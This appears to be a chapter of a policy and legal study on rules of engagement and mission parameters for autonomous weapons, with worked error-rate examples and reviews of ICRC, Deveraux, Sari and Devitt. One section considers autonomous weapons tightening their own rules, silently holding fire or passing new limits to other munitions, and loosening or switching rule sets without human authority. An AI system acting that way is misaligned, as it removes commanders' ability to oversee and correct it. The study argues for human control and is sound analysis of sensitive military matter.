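A no-fire area translates well into software. Suppose a commander wants to protect a hospital from the tank-hunting munitions discussed in earlier sections, and staff draw its boundary on a digital map. Fragments can travel 150 metres, the map and navigation may be wrong by 25 metres, and a tank moving at 10 metres a second can cover 80 metres during an eight-second dive. The margin around the hospital should therefore be at least the sum of these distances, 255 metres. The software rejects any aim point inside the enlarged boundary, and engineers can test it with thousands of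 points on both sides of the line and check every result.

Even this rule usually has an exception that is harder to program. Troops who come under fire from inside a no-fire area may normally shoot back to defend themselves. A munition could stay out of the area without error and still be unable to detect when the exception applies. The simplest solution is to leave the exception out of the munition's settings and let the troops call for another weapon.

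Identification rules are harder for a machine to apply than they look. Rule 31 A requires forces to identify a target "by visual means", which include binoculars, telescopes and periscopes. The drafters seem to have assumed that a person would be looking through them. A neural network that examines camera images arguably identifies targets visually too, but it can make mistakes that no observer with binoculars would make. Rule 31 C requires several means of identification, and a daylight camera and a heat camera would count as two. If both feed the same network, a misleading vehicle shape may cause the same error in both sets of images.

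Hostile intent is the hardest concept to translate for a machine. Cole and colleagues define it by capability and intention, and warn that no checklist can settle it. They list possible signs, including aiming weapons, taking up an attack profile, coming within weapon range and ignoring warnings. *Rules of Engagement* adds that an imminent attack is not necessarily an immediate one, and that forces should judge from all the facts known at the time.

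Suppose a speedboat heads straight for an uncrewed patrol vessel, comes within weapon range and doesn't answer the radio. An attacker might do this, but so might a smuggler fleeing the coastguard or a fisherman with a broken radio. Engineers could give each sign a score and let the vessel fire above some total. They could prove that the software adds the scores correctly, but they would struggle to prove that the total measures intent. They would need many past encounters in which the other side's intent was known. Attacks are rare, and when a crew fires first, nobody learns what the boat would have done next.

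Forces can get more evidence by testing the other side's reaction. Troops at a checkpoint use signs, loudspeakers, barriers and warning shots partly to see how an approaching driver responds. A machine could carry out these steps too, without the fear that can make a soldier rush them. Its operator would still have to judge whether a driver who kept going was attacking or hadn't understood the warnings.

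People also misjudge intent. In 1988 the crew of the American cruiser *Vincennes* mistook an Iranian airliner for an attacking fighter and killed all 290 people on board. The ship's combat system had recorded the airliner climbing while crew members reported it was descending. The case supports using machines to give the person who decides better information, such as a display that flags when the crew's reports contradict the data, although the altitude data alone couldn't establish the pilot's intention.

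Cherry and Johnson, in *Maintaining Command and Control (C2) of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, compare a platoon of Marines to a self-driving car, since both have some freedom within limits that others set. The Marines follow orders, the law and the rules of engagement, and the car follows programmed restrictions. The comparison works for a no-fire area but less well for a rule with gaps, because Marines who know why they are guarding a bridge can often handle a case that the order didn't mention. The car can rely only on what its designers anticipated and what it learned in training.

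### Rules for operators and rules for weapons

Boddens Hosang, a senior legal official at the Dutch defence ministry, argues in a 2021 chapter written in a personal capacity that the classic ROE system can cope with autonomous weapons. He adds that it may eventually need to move from rules aimed at operators to rules for specific weapons. Existing rules limit a weapon's effects or use without explaining how to operate it. For example, an order may ban unobserved artillery fire without specifying how gunners should aim.

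Use and operation are harder to separate in an autonomous weapon, because the way the software recognises a tank also determines what the weapon attacks. A weapon-specific rule could deal with this by permitting one model of munition, with one version of its software, against named vehicle types in a particular area. But a brigade with 12 kinds of drone might then need 12 sets of rules and have to revise one whenever a manufacturer updated its software.

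Vestner (2021), of the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, is more optimistic about ROE as an existing tool. In *Military Operations and Artificial Intelligence*, he suggests that ROE could define where a system may act, which tasks it may perform, when it must check the time and what it must report as unexpected. They could also allow different degrees of autonomy in different phases of an operation. In the Lieber Institute's *Rules of Engagement as a Regulatory Framework for Military Artificial Intelligence* (2024), he adds that ROE already combine political, military and legal concerns and can be tailored to a single mission. They also usually state who may change which limits at each level of command, and they could require a commander to seek legal advice or refer an unfamiliar situation to a higher level of command. ROE can narrow the operational envelope but can't widen it without new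 tests and approval.

In November 2024, Kwik, Bérénice Boutin and Marten Zwanenburg put the question to a workshop at the Asser Institute in The Hague, where they planned for 15 invited experts to draft rules for a hypothetical case. The institute's *DILEMA-ELSA Lab Workshop on Rules of Engagement for Military AI* (2024) explains that many operators lack the background to use a long technical account of an AI system, so a short instruction may help them more. An authority could ban use of the system in untested conditions, where pressure would lead operators to trust it too readily, or where relying on it would damage public support.

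The experts agreed that ROE remain fundamental, but the Asser Institute's *Controlling Military Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that AI's complexity and unpredictability may require a new approach. It recommends flexible directives written for AI systems and the context in which forces use them. The institute's separate summary, *Can Rules of Engagement and military directives effectively control military AI?* (2025), also calls for risk assessments, clear instructions and continuing operator training.

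The workshop's doubts seem justified, because a numbered sentence has to be short enough for a tired operator to remember, while an engineer needs exact boundaries, margins and software versions. A force could write a detailed directive for staff and engineers and give crews a one-page extract. The organisers had also asked which risks such rules couldn't reduce. An undiscovered software fault is probably one, since a force can't tell crews to avoid conditions it doesn't know are dangerous.

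### Why people should make the changes

Elected leaders answer for starting or widening a war, and a change in the rules of engagement can do either. In the Sanremo example, the force had a military reason to enter Bravo's waters, but its superiors refused permission for diplomatic reasons, which no sensor on a ship could have detected. If software had changed the rule, voters and legislators would have had no official to question about the change, except perhaps the one who bought the software.

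The risk of escalation is closely related. *As NATO Mulls Response To Trespassing Russian Warplanes* (Jozwiak, 2025) reports that Estonia called a meeting of NATO's governing council in September 2025 after Russian warplanes entered its airspace. Allies had escorted the jets away but shot down Russian drones over Poland, and some were debating whether to shoot down Russian aircraft with pilots aboard, as Turkey had done in 2015. An air defence system could establish that a jet had crossed the border, but whether to fire depended on how Moscow was likely to respond and how much danger the allies were prepared to accept.

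Forces also need one chain of command because an enemy may treat them as a single opponent. If one uncrewed vessel loosens its own rules and fires, the enemy may retaliate against a crewed ship whose captain still has orders to avoid a fight and had no warning that the vessel's rules had changed.

A person also has to be legally responsible for a looser rule, because a program can't stand trial or explain its reasoning to an inquiry. NATO's doctrine for air operations, *AJP-3.3*, states that following the ROE in force doesn't guarantee that an action is lawful. The United States entered a reservation against that sentence. Under NATO's wording, an operator who follows the rules must still consider the law. If obeying the rules gives an operator more protection than that wording suggests, it matters even more that an identifiable person wrote them.

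These reasons don't depend on people making better decisions than machines. They would still apply if software predicted an enemy's reaction more accurately than a general could, though the general would then be foolish to ignore the prediction. Reserving the decision for people slows the response. Euronews reported concern that national caveats make it harder for NATO's top commander to respond immediately. Governments can reduce the delay by approving some rules in advance and letting a commander near the scene activate them.

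### When a machine tightens its own rules

Almost any commander may tighten the rules, so it might seem reasonable to let a machine do the same. A munition that does not attack a tank because it detects a bus beside it has probably done what its commander would want. Grimal and Pollard's *The Duty to Take Precautions in Hostilities, and the Disobeying of Orders* considers the more extreme question of whether a future robot should refuse an order that appears unlawful or breaks national ROE.

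Even when holding fire is the right choice, the commander needs to know. If ten munitions stopped attacking without reporting it, they would leave a road open while headquarters still believed they were guarding it. Enemies could also learn what makes the munitions hold fire, then put medical markings on their tanks.

A stricter rule can make deadly force more likely. Cole and colleagues point out that ROE sometimes forbid warning shots, which removes one of the less harmful ways to stop an approaching boat. A machine that disabled its own warning shots might fire to kill sooner, even though it would be formally more restricted.

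A sensible compromise would let an attack munition decline a particular target and, if it still had a link, report the refusal. It shouldn't adopt a new rule for later targets or pass one on to other munitions. A person who receives several such reports can decide whether to tighten the rules for everybody.

### Switching between approved sets of rules

A force could load several sets of rules before launch and let the machine choose among them. An uncrewed vessel might have a patrol set that allows only self-defence and a wartime set that allows attacks on enemy warships. If the vessel's software switched to the wartime set on the basis of explosions and radio traffic, it would have made the most important decision, that war had begun, even though officials had approved every rule in both sets.

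The risk grows with the number of vessels. If each vessel wrongly switches to the wartime set only once in 1,000 days on average, and these errors are independent, the chance that at least one of 20 vessels does so during a 60-day patrol is about 70%. If a vessel can send its new status to the rest, a single error could change the rules for the whole fleet.

Vestner notes that some have suggested letting AI choose the applicable ROE according to its environment or mission. He considers matching rules to situations "not an overly complicated rational process", but would not let software that manages ROE exceed the authority it has been given. He also warns that AI could make rules so varied and quick to change that people would struggle to oversee them.

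Matching the rules to the situation is simple when the trigger is something like a line on a map. A vessel could switch to stricter rules as it entered a neutral country's waters, provided a person had chosen the line and the rules on each side. Whether a war has started is a political question, so the wartime rules should stay locked until an authorised person activates them with a message the vessel can authenticate. Retained rules already work this way for human crews. A vessel out of contact would have to keep following its patrol rules, even if war had started.

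### Self-defence without a crew

American commanders keep the right and duty to defend their units, whatever limits the ROE place on the mission. A hostile act or demonstrated hostile intent triggers that right. Allowing an uncrewed vessel to exercise it automatically would therefore let the machine bypass almost every other rule, and would require it to judge hostile intent.

An uncrewed vessel may not have the same claim to protection as a crewed one. *Rules of Engagement* explains that in most operations short of war, American forces may not use deadly force to protect property that isn't essential to the mission. But according to the Lieber Institute's *New Edition of The Commander’s Handbook on the Law of Naval Operations*, the US Navy's 2022 legal handbook allows a vessel to be a warship without a crew or commander aboard. An attack on such a vessel looks more like an attack on American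 forces than ordinary damage to property.

The Sanremo rules allow a more useful distinction, based on who would be in danger if the vessel were lost. Drafters can prohibit the use of force to protect property, permit only non-deadly force, or permit deadly force. A separate rule permits deadly force where damage to property would create an imminent threat to life in the unit. That rule might permit deadly force to defend an uncrewed vessel whose radar was protecting a crewed ship from missiles, but not to defend an empty survey vessel that a foreign boat was trying to tow away.

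Force is also less often necessary when a vessel has no crew. A captain with 200 sailors aboard may have to act before an approaching boat opens fire. An uncrewed vessel can wait, sound an alarm, turn away, erase its data or accept damage, because the worst result is losing the vessel. If the area is clear, it can also shoot down an incoming missile without killing anyone. The American directive makes a similar distinction when it exempts supervised weapons from senior review if they defend uncrewed vehicles, but only if they target objects rather than people.

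Deadly force against people should need a decision by a remote commander, and a vessel that has lost its link should try to escape. Opponents can reasonably object that other countries will capture or destroy uncrewed vessels if nothing shoots back, but a government can still respond when and how its leaders choose. After Iran shot down an American surveillance drone in June 2019, President Trump called off a planned strike, writing that the 150 deaths he had been told to expect were not proportionate to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. If the drone or another machine had retaliated automatically, he could not have made that choice.

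### Changes that nobody calls a change

A rule that only senior authorities can loosen gives little protection if a technician can get the same result by changing the settings. In the earlier air defence example, the crew was under weapons tight and could fire at three hostile aircraft out of 40. If an engineer then adjusts the classification software to catch slow attack drones, many of which fly at about the speed of a light aircraft, the new criteria might label six of the 12 unidentified aircraft as hostile. The crew could then fire at nine aircraft, even though the status is still weapons tight and no commander has issued a new rule.

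The same thing can happen under weapons free if somebody lets a list of identification codes expire. Friendly aircraft that relied on those codes become unidentified, so the crew may fire at them. In an attack munition, adding a model of lorry to the target library would widen the attack if civilians also drove that model. Lowering the match threshold, which developers may treat as a technical choice, would also widen it.

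Normal drafting practice makes these changes easy to miss. *Rules of Engagement* advises commanders to keep tactics and safety procedures out of ROE so that the rules stay short and commanders keep their flexibility. This is good advice for a rifle company, but for an autonomous weapon it means that a setting that determines who may be attacked can be in a technical manual, outside the process for requesting and approving ROE. The engineers who maintain the software may never see the rules, which are often secret, and the lawyers who write them may not know the setting exists.

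Vestner expects programming and operators' inputs to take over much of the role of formal orders to AI systems. If so, an engineer who edits a target library can have as much influence as an officer who issues an order, without the officer's authority or duty to report to a superior.

Forces could judge a change to a system's settings by its effects rather than its label. Before loading new settings, staff would replay recorded radar tracks or video through the old and new versions under the current ROE and list every object that only the new version would attack. If the list included six light aircraft, the proposal would go to whoever had the power to loosen the air defence rules. A change that added no targets could follow the normal software process. Replay would miss situations that weren't in the recordings, so staff would also have to consider new places, new civilian traffic and enemy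 deception.

Each ROE message could then include the version numbers of the approved settings, along with the usual list of rules. The US Army's lawyers similarly suggest dating every soldier's pocket card, or printing new cards in a different colour when the rules change and collecting and destroying the old ones. A munition could display the date of its rules and block arming before launch if they didn't match the latest message. The crew would then have to load the approved settings or ask a superior why they differed.

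## Mission parameters: what a commander fixes before activation

Rules of engagement limit what any mission may do, and the commander's mission parameters narrow those limits further. If a munition has no data link, these parameters are the last instructions a person gives it. The commander therefore has to decide in advance much of what a pilot could decide while looking at the target.

### The parameters and what they control

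Suppose a brigade wants to destroy tanks gathering behind the enemy's front, and plans to send the tank-hunting munition from earlier sections. An invented order might set these limits:

| Parameter | Order | What it controls | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target type | Tracked armoured vehicles | Which objects should trigger a strike | Which tank, and whether its crew is surrendering |
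| Area | 25 square km of farmland | What the munition can encounter | Who enters during the flight |
| Duration | Stop searching at 05:40 | How old the commander's information can get | What changes before then |
| Number of engagements | One | How much harm a mistake can do before a person looks again | Whether the one strike is right |
| Abort conditions | Break off if another vehicle is within 100 metres or the position is uncertain | What happens when the munition detects a problem | Anything its sensors can't detect |

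When commanders set the target type, they also decide what the weapon should do if it can't find the intended target. *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Sari, 2026) describes the SPICE-250, an Israeli guided munition that recognises types of target. The operator normally assigns one target to each weapon. The manufacturer has suggested that a later version might choose a substitute if it can't find that target, and leaves users to decide whether to allow this under their own policy and rules of engagement. A commander who allowed it would be authorising the weapon to search for another target, not just to strike a known object.

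The order should also separate the route from the search area. In a report for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac (2021) observe that states have not made clear how far an autonomous weapon may travel as part of an attack. The commander can concentrate on the search area if the munition starts looking for targets only when it arrives there, but must also assess every village under the flight path if it looks for targets on the way.

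Marking out an area doesn't make everything inside it a target. The 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions forbids attackers from treating several separate military objectives in a town as a single one. According to Boulanin and colleagues, however, some states presume that anyone or anything in a defined area of heavy fighting, sometimes called a "kill box", is a legitimate target.

A time limit depends on when the clock starts. If the order allows 40 minutes from launch and the launch is half an hour late, the munition may be searching ground that nobody has observed for over an hour. Setting a fixed time of day for the search to end avoids this.

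The limit on engagements should apply to the whole mission, because 20 one-way munitions can make 20 strikes even though each can strike only once. If jamming stops the munitions from communicating, they can't keep a shared count of strikes, so the commander has to limit how many are launched.

Abort conditions work best when the weapon can sense them directly. The radar-hunting Harpy breaks off its dive if the radar stops transmitting. A broader condition would make a weapon disengage whenever it detected a risk to civilians or their property. Sari thinks this would remove the need to weigh civilian harm, but would severely limit the weapon's usefulness. Avoiding all risk to civilian property would be especially hard, since a tank in farmland is usually near a barn or a fence.

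### The duty to judge every possible strike

In a position paper first published in October 2025 and since revised, the ICRC holds that a commander who activates an autonomous weapon must judge every strike it could make, whoever or whatever might trigger it, across the whole area and for as long as the weapon is active. A pilot who attacks one tank, by contrast, has only one strike to judge. The commander must also allow for relevant changes that are reasonably foreseeable. These include a market opening at seven and families fleeing a village that the brigade is about to shell.

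The ICRC starts from the premise that people must decide whether an attack is lawful. With an autonomous weapon, they have to decide before activation, without knowing which object will trigger a strike, so they have to consider every object that could. This is feasible only if strict limits keep the number of possible outcomes small.

The ICRC therefore treats each engagement as an attack that begins when a person activates the weapon. It draws a parallel with a 1996 protocol on mines, which applies several of the rules on attacks from the moment soldiers lay a mine. The United States took a different view in a 2019 working paper, which Boulanin and colleagues quote. It argued that merely activating a weapon might not be an attack, and that a single firing might be only part of one. On that view, some legal duties could arise after activation. But a commander who has no link to the munition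 can't act on them then, so it is prudent to make the assessment before activation on either view.

The law sets no maximum interval between judgment and strike. Boulanin and colleagues found that states mostly think the acceptable interval depends on the surroundings, and must be shorter where conditions are more changeable and civilians are more likely to be present. Some states and experts read the duty of "constant care" as requiring supervision throughout the operation. Others reply that the law requires only the precautions that are feasible at the time.

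### Distinction, proportionality and precautions

The rule of distinction requires attackers to direct force only at combatants and military objectives. If a weapon will strike some time after activation, its targets' legal status must not change in the meantime. The ICRC considers this likely for tanks, warships and military radars, which are military objectives by nature, but not for a target such as a hotel housing troops, which is a military objective only while the troops are there.

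A person's status can change within seconds. The ICRC points out that a soldier laying down a rifle to surrender and one about to shoulder it may look alike to a sensor. Countries don't agree on whether a white flag signals surrender or a wish to negotiate. The ICRC finds it difficult to imagine realistic combat in which an autonomous weapon could attack people without a significant risk of breaking the law.

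Deveraux is more optimistic. He sees no technological reason why machines couldn't recognise a fighter by a weapon, a uniform and presence in an enemy-held area, and he expects them to get better at recognising surrender. He also notes that the philosopher Robert Sparrow, a critic of autonomous weapons, concedes that surrender is easier to recognise in some other kinds of warfare. That may support using these weapons against ships, but it offers little support for using them where they might encounter a wounded soldier whose weapon is still within reach.

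The principle of distinction also forbids indiscriminate attacks. In the ICRC's view, launching a weapon against troop carriers would be indiscriminate if the commander could reasonably expect civilian vehicles in the area to trigger strikes, or did not know what else might trigger one.

Proportionality weighs expected civilian harm against military advantage, and both can change during a flight. Destroying a tank that is about to lead an assault gives more military advantage than destroying one that has broken down, and a strike beside a substation might cut off a hospital's electricity. The ICRC counts such indirect effects as civilian harm if they are reasonably foreseeable. The commander should check whether a strike would be acceptable against the least valuable tank in the area with the most civilians around it, and tighten the parameters if it would not.

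Commanders can sometimes consider several strikes together. The ICRC gives the example of loitering munitions that attack radars as part of a larger attack on an air defence system. Each strike then contributes to the advantage of the whole attack, provided that attack has definite limits. Commanders must justify each strike separately when the targets are unrelated tanks in the same area.

Precautions include checking targets, choosing weapons and tactics that reduce civilian harm, giving warnings where circumstances permit, and cancelling attacks that turn out to be unlawful. The ICRC argues that a feature such as a self-deactivation timer does not by itself fulfil the duty to take precautions. A force also may not use an autonomous weapon as an excuse for omitting a precaution that another weapon would have allowed. If the brigade has a remotely piloted drone that can do the same job while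 an operator watches the road, the law may require it to use the drone. The commander therefore has to ask whether an autonomous weapon is the right choice before setting any parameters.

### The limits the Red Cross proposes

The ICRC wants states to turn much of this into explicit treaty rules that would:

- ban weapons whose effects users can't sufficiently understand, predict and explain
- ban weapons designed or used to attack people
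- restrict the rest to targets that are military objectives by nature
- limit how long, how widely and on what scale they operate, including the number of engagements
- confine them to situations with no civilians or civilian objects present
- require supervision and timely intervention as far as feasible, and otherwise an effective way for the weapon to destroy or neutralise itself

Some of these limits have precedents. A 1907 convention on naval contact mines required certain mines to become harmless once their users lost control of them. The treaty banning cluster munitions exempts some weapons that release fewer than ten submunitions, each designed to detect and engage a single object.

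The brigade's order would satisfy the restriction on targets and set limits on area, time and engagements. But if farmers are driving in the search area, it would break the rule on situations, which is the most demanding of the proposals. The ICRC bases that rule partly on existing practice, since forces have mostly used these weapons away from civilians. A commander could object that one munition over farmland might do less harm than an artillery barrage on the same tanks. That argument is strong if artillery is the only alternative, but weaker if the force could use a weapon whose operator sees the target before the strike.

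### A worked example: false matches and search area

In this example with invented numbers, a munition searches 100 square km containing 200 civilian vehicles and mistakes one civilian vehicle in 1,000 for a tank. If *p* is the false match rate and *N* the number of civilian vehicles it examines, the chance of at least one wrong match is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ.

| Mission | Civilian vehicles | False match rate | Chance of at least one wrong match |
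|---|---|---|---|
| Full area | 200 | 1 in 1,000 | 18% |
| Area cut to 25 square km | 50 | 1 in 1,000 | 5% |
| Full area, traffic doubles | 400 | 1 in 1,000 | 33% |
| Full area, poor conditions | 200 | 1 in 100 | 87% |

The commander controls the size of the area directly, but traffic, weather or a longer flight can undo the benefit of reducing it. If 50 new vehicles enter the smaller area every hour, the munition will have examined 200 after three hours, and the chance of a wrong match will be back at 18%.

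Staff can also start from the risk they are willing to accept. To keep the chance of a wrong match below *x*, the munition can examine at most about −ln(1 − *x*)/*p* civilian vehicles, where *p* is the chance of a wrong match for each vehicle. For a 1% risk, the limit is ten vehicles in normal conditions, or 5 square km at the density in the example, and one vehicle in poor conditions.

Limiting the number of engagements reduces the risk of repeated wrong strikes. In poor conditions, a weapon that could keep attacking would have about a 60% chance of making at least two wrong matches. A limit of one engagement prevents a second wrong strike, but the weapon may still hit a family car in its only engagement.

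All these figures assume that every vehicle carries the same risk and that a mistake about one vehicle doesn't make a mistake about the next more likely. Real errors tend to cluster. The ICRC notes that the time of day, the weather and enemy countermeasures can all affect sensors, and these would affect many vehicles at once. It also warns that a weapon meant for utility trucks used by enemy soldiers could easily attack similar trucks carrying fleeing civilians. If one truck in a column of refugees matches the target profile, the others probably will too.

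Suppose the false match rate is 1 in 100 on one day in ten and practically zero on the others. The average is still 1 in 1,000, but the chance of at least one wrong match among 200 vehicles on a random day is about 9%, not the 18% that a constant rate would give. On a bad day the chance is 87%, with about two wrong matches expected. The average rate therefore overstates the danger on most days and badly understates it on the bad days, when the munition should not be launched. The commander needs the rate for the conditions during the mission, and an abort condition in case they worsen.

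The commander should also ask whether testers measured the error rate per vehicle or per look. If the rate is 1 in 1,000 per look and the munition passes each of 200 vehicles ten times, it has 2,000 chances to make a mistake. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one is about 86%. But if a particular vehicle's shape causes the errors, ten looks at it may be little riskier than one.

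None of these percentages by itself determines whether the mission is lawful. At 18%, a commander would struggle to argue that a wrong match was not reasonably foreseeable. At 5%, the argument is a little easier, but 50 civilian vehicles would still be in the area, so the ICRC's proposed rule would forbid the mission.

### Deveraux's four pillars

Deveraux agrees that the most important human decisions come before activation, but he thinks American commanders have too little guidance on making them. He observes that the word "appropriate" appears nearly two dozen times in the US directive on autonomous weapons. His proposed framework for employing the weapons has four pillars:

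- Certification: one organisation, such as the Army's artillery or aviation centre, would manage doctrine and training. Operators would earn a formal qualification through coursework and simulated missions.
- Authority: policy would state which commanders may release which weapons, and what they must do first. If a trained and certified staff planned a lawful engagement, that would satisfy the requirement for appropriate human judgment.
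- Restrictions: the department would forbid certain uses, and commanders would add limits for each mission.
- Accountability: units would report and investigate unintended engagements, and the department might keep a database of mishaps like the one it uses for aviation safety.

The restrictions include his employment checklist. Besides limits on route, area, time and targets, it has an item for the tactical reasons for using an autonomous weapon, such as jammed communications, a lack of air support or a unit in extreme danger. That item is probably the most valuable on the list, because a staff that has to write down why it needs an autonomous weapon will find it harder to ignore an alternative that keeps a person watching.

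In one of Deveraux's scenarios, loitering munitions monitor a main supply route that the enemy must use to move fuel and ammunition. Their parameters might allow an attack on any group of three or more vehicles, or on a bulk fuel carrier, during hours that fit the brigade's offensive. Certified operators help plan the mission, and a commander authorises it in a published order. The operators watch when they can, but the munitions may continue without them if communications fail. Surveillance afterwards checks what they hit. Munitions that find no target request instructions, return to base or fly to a designated area to self-destruct.

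Three vehicles travelling together could also be an aid convoy or families leaving a village, and a fuel tanker may be supplying a hospital. Elsewhere in the monograph, Deveraux suggests that policy could forbid attacks on wheeled military vehicles that are easy to confuse with civilian ones. But he resists limiting the weapons to a few easily recognised targets because that would make them less useful. The supply-route mission shows how allowing a wider range of targets could endanger civilians. A qualified staff could follow all four pillars and still launch an indiscriminate attack, because the pillars mostly establish who made the decision and how. The plan would be much easier to defend if reconnaissance had shown that only military traffic used the road during those hours.

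### Who should hold release authority

Release authority is the power to approve the launch or activation of a weapon. Deveraux warns against reserving it for the secretary of war or a combatant commander because he says this would turn "a tactical tool into a strategic weapon" and limit its use. He proposes that release authority vary by theatre and type of weapon, as it does for the Army Tactical Missile System and for mines that forces scatter from a distance. A joint task force or division might control weapons that operate deep in enemy territory, while brigades or even battalions might control less controversial ones.

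Speed supports his case, because while a request passes through several headquarters, the reconnaissance behind it gets older and the tanks may leave. Requiring a more senior officer's approval can also make the judgment less informed, since a battalion commander may know which farms near the road still have people in them and a general 300 kilometres away probably doesn't.

But Deveraux's own history of these weapons gives a reason for caution. In the 1990s the US Air Force and Army jointly began the Low Cost Autonomous Attack Submunition, a project to build a small weapon that searched for ground targets by itself. Tests succeeded, but the Defense Department never fielded the weapon. According to Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defense, the department's leaders worried that the risk of unintended engagements was too high, especially with a larger search area or a longer mission.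 A battalion commander under attack has strong reasons to expand the search area and lengthen the mission.

Local commanders also see only their own share of the risk. If 100 units each fly one mission with a 5% chance of a wrong match, the chance of at least one wrong match across the force is over 99%, and about five missions will probably have one. At 1% per mission, the chance of at least one is still 63%. Each commander's decision may be reasonable, but only a higher headquarters can see the total risk or judge how a strike on an aid convoy would affect the whole campaign.

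Forces could deal with both problems by tying release authority to the mission parameters as well as to the type of weapon. A battalion might approve a 20-minute search for tanks over 5 square km that its own drones are watching. A larger area, a longer flight or a more ambiguous target would need approval from brigade or division. Headquarters would cap the number of missions and lower the cap if investigators found that weapons had misidentified targets. This would let a battalion act quickly within narrow limits, while someone outside its battle decided whether to allow riskier missions.

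### Advance control directives

In *Meaningful Human Command*, Devitt (2023) proposes a more thorough way to prepare, in which people think decisions through beforehand and record them in an advance control directive. She argues that people could do this for autonomous systems that act too fast to follow, systems that act so rarely that their operators stop paying attention, and swarms that do too much at once. The directive is modelled on the advance care directive, in which patients specify the treatment they want if they later become unable to decide for themselves.

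A commander would prepare the directive with lawyers, engineers and people with operational experience. They would rehearse the mission in simulation at a speed people can follow, for example by slowing down missile defence or speeding up a long undersea patrol. The team would then decide what the system may do and what should trigger each action. When the system regained contact, it would send the commander a record of what it had done.

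Devitt's outline of the document includes:

- the system's capabilities, vulnerabilities and suitable conditions
- the missions and parameters it authorises
- legal obligations and safety procedures
- the commander's goals, values and attitude to risk
- who is responsible for which functions
- how to recover a damaged system
- what data the system must record for later review

A list of mission parameters sets the weapon's limits. A directive would also record why the commander thought those limits were right, which would help investigators distinguish bad judgment from bad luck. Devitt argues that if a force considers an autonomous weapon justified, it should have a directive that explains why. She doesn't argue that any particular weapon is justified.

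She also borrows the idea of informed consent, under which a patient's directive may be invalid if it rests on misleading or insufficient information. She argues that a commander can't be fully responsible for the result if someone withheld facts to serve an agenda. For example, if a supplier reports a false match rate of 1 in 1,000 without disclosing that it was measured only in clear weather, the commander's approval of a mission in fog carries little weight.

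Devitt concedes, citing extensive evidence, that advance care directives in medicine often make no difference to the outcomes that matter, because illnesses change quickly and few conversations go deep enough to cover what happens. She replies that engineers can restrict an autonomous system to a few functions, and that the system won't reconsider the agreement. Both make the weapon easier to plan for, but the battlefield can still change as unpredictably as an illness.

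The analogy also fails in two ways that matter for weapons. In a hospital, relatives and doctors can work out what the patient would have wanted in a situation the directive doesn't mention, but nobody can do this for a munition that is out of contact. And patients make decisions about their own bodies, while a commander authorises harm to others. Devitt points out that commanders still risk legal responsibility and moral injury, the lasting distress of having taken part in something they believe was wrong. The people on the road, however, have agreed to nothing, so the commander's consent can establish who must answer for a strike but can't make it right.

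### Whether a decision made beforehand can count as judgment

Sari argues that a commander can't make every legal judgment about a strike before activating the weapon. He divides the legal duty to verify a target into four tasks: gathering information, assessing its reliability, deciding whether the target is a military objective, and confirming that the object about to be struck is that target. A commander can decide before launch that enemy air defence radars are lawful targets, but nobody can confirm that a particular radar is one of them until the weapon has found it. Nor can anyone finish weighing civilian harm against military advantage without knowing what and where the target is.

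This creates a problem for the ICRC's view that people must make all the legal determinations before activation. According to Sari, anyone who holds that view must conclude either that every autonomous weapon is unlawful, which the ICRC does not believe, or that a machine may perform part of the legal assessment. He accepts the second conclusion, provided the machine performs its part well enough. He also requires people to do the checking where they feasibly can and would do it better, unless the military disadvantage of involving them clearly outweighs the protection their involvement offers.

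The ICRC could reply that a commander doesn't need to know which ship will trigger a weapon if the only ships in that stretch of sea are enemy warships and will remain so until the weapon switches off. A judgment that any ship there is a lawful target covers each of them, but only if no other ships are present or arrive. Over the 25 square km of the worked example, the chance of a wrong match is still about 5%, so the commander knows that the order may produce a strike that nobody would have approved. Sari's objection is therefore strongest where lawful and unlawful targets are mixed, which is also where the ICRC would forbid the weapon.

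Devitt's simulations suggest a practical test of proposed parameters. Staff could show the commander a series of strikes that the parameters would permit, varying the tank, the hour and the people nearby, and ask for a decision on each one. If the commander approves most of them but refuses to hit a tank that has stopped beside a school bus, the parameters are too permissive, and the staff should add an abort condition and run the test again.

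Even if the commander approved sixty simulated strikes in a row, the true refusal rate could still be about 5%, by the same 3/*n* rule that applies to test failures. The simulation would also contain only situations that somebody had thought to include. But the exercise would show whether the commander had decided about the strikes or merely signed the order. If a case the commander would refuse could plausibly arise during the flight, and no setting can exclude it, the brigade needs a weapon that a person can still stop.

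## Changing the mission after launch

Plans for a weapon in flight go out of date quickly when jamming starts, a storm blocks the route, or the targeted tanks drive away. An operator or the software then has to change the route, the search or the target, and the commander's judgment before launch may not cover the changed mission.

### Which changes the machine may make

US rules suggest a rough division of decisions between operator and weapon. The Department of Defense lets a semi-autonomous weapon track targets, rank the ones an operator has selected and decide when to fire, provided the operator decides which targets to engage. A weapon that can't finish within the intended time and area must break off or get an operator's input, so it can't extend either limit by itself. *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* (Scharre, 2023) dates the area limit to 2023. Scharre led the group that drafted the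 2012 version of the rules, which limited only time.

| Change | Who usually decides | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Route around weather, obstacles or air defences | Machine | Conditions change faster than an operator can replan |
| Choice and direction of sensors | Machine | The best choice depends on light and angle at that moment |
| Sharing of tasks within a group | Machine | Members run low on fuel or crash |
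| New class of target | Person | It changes what the weapon will destroy, perhaps beyond what testers have covered |
| Wider or different area | Person | The commander hasn't assessed who is there |
| Longer search | Person | The commander's information keeps getting older |
| Looser rules of engagement | Person | Only the authority that holds a rule may loosen it, by a formal amendment |

An operator who can reach the weapon should be free to narrow any of the mission's limits at once. Widening one should need approval from whoever would have had to approve the wider mission before launch. Moving the search area should need the same approval even if its size stays the same, because 25 square km a little further east contains different farms. There may be no one on the battlefield who can approve a new class of target. If the change takes a reviewed weapon outside its approval, it needs a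 new senior review, which a brigade can't obtain while the munition is circling.

### When a new route is a new decision

Changing the route can put different people in danger, even though it looks like a matter for the machine. Suppose a munition flying at 50 metres a second meets a jammer and makes a 24 km detour. It arrives eight minutes late, so the reconnaissance behind the mission is eight minutes older. The detour also crosses a village that the commander never considered. If the munition is already looking for targets and examines 100 civilian vehicles on the way, with a false match rate of one in 1,000, it has about a 10% chance of mistaking at least one for a tank. Even with its sensors off, it could crash in the village, or air defences could shoot it down there.

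Changes in sensors and tasks can have similar effects. A munition that switches from its daylight camera to its heat sensor may confuse tractors with tanks more often. If one drone passes a target to another with a larger warhead, a house that was outside the blast radius may now be inside it.

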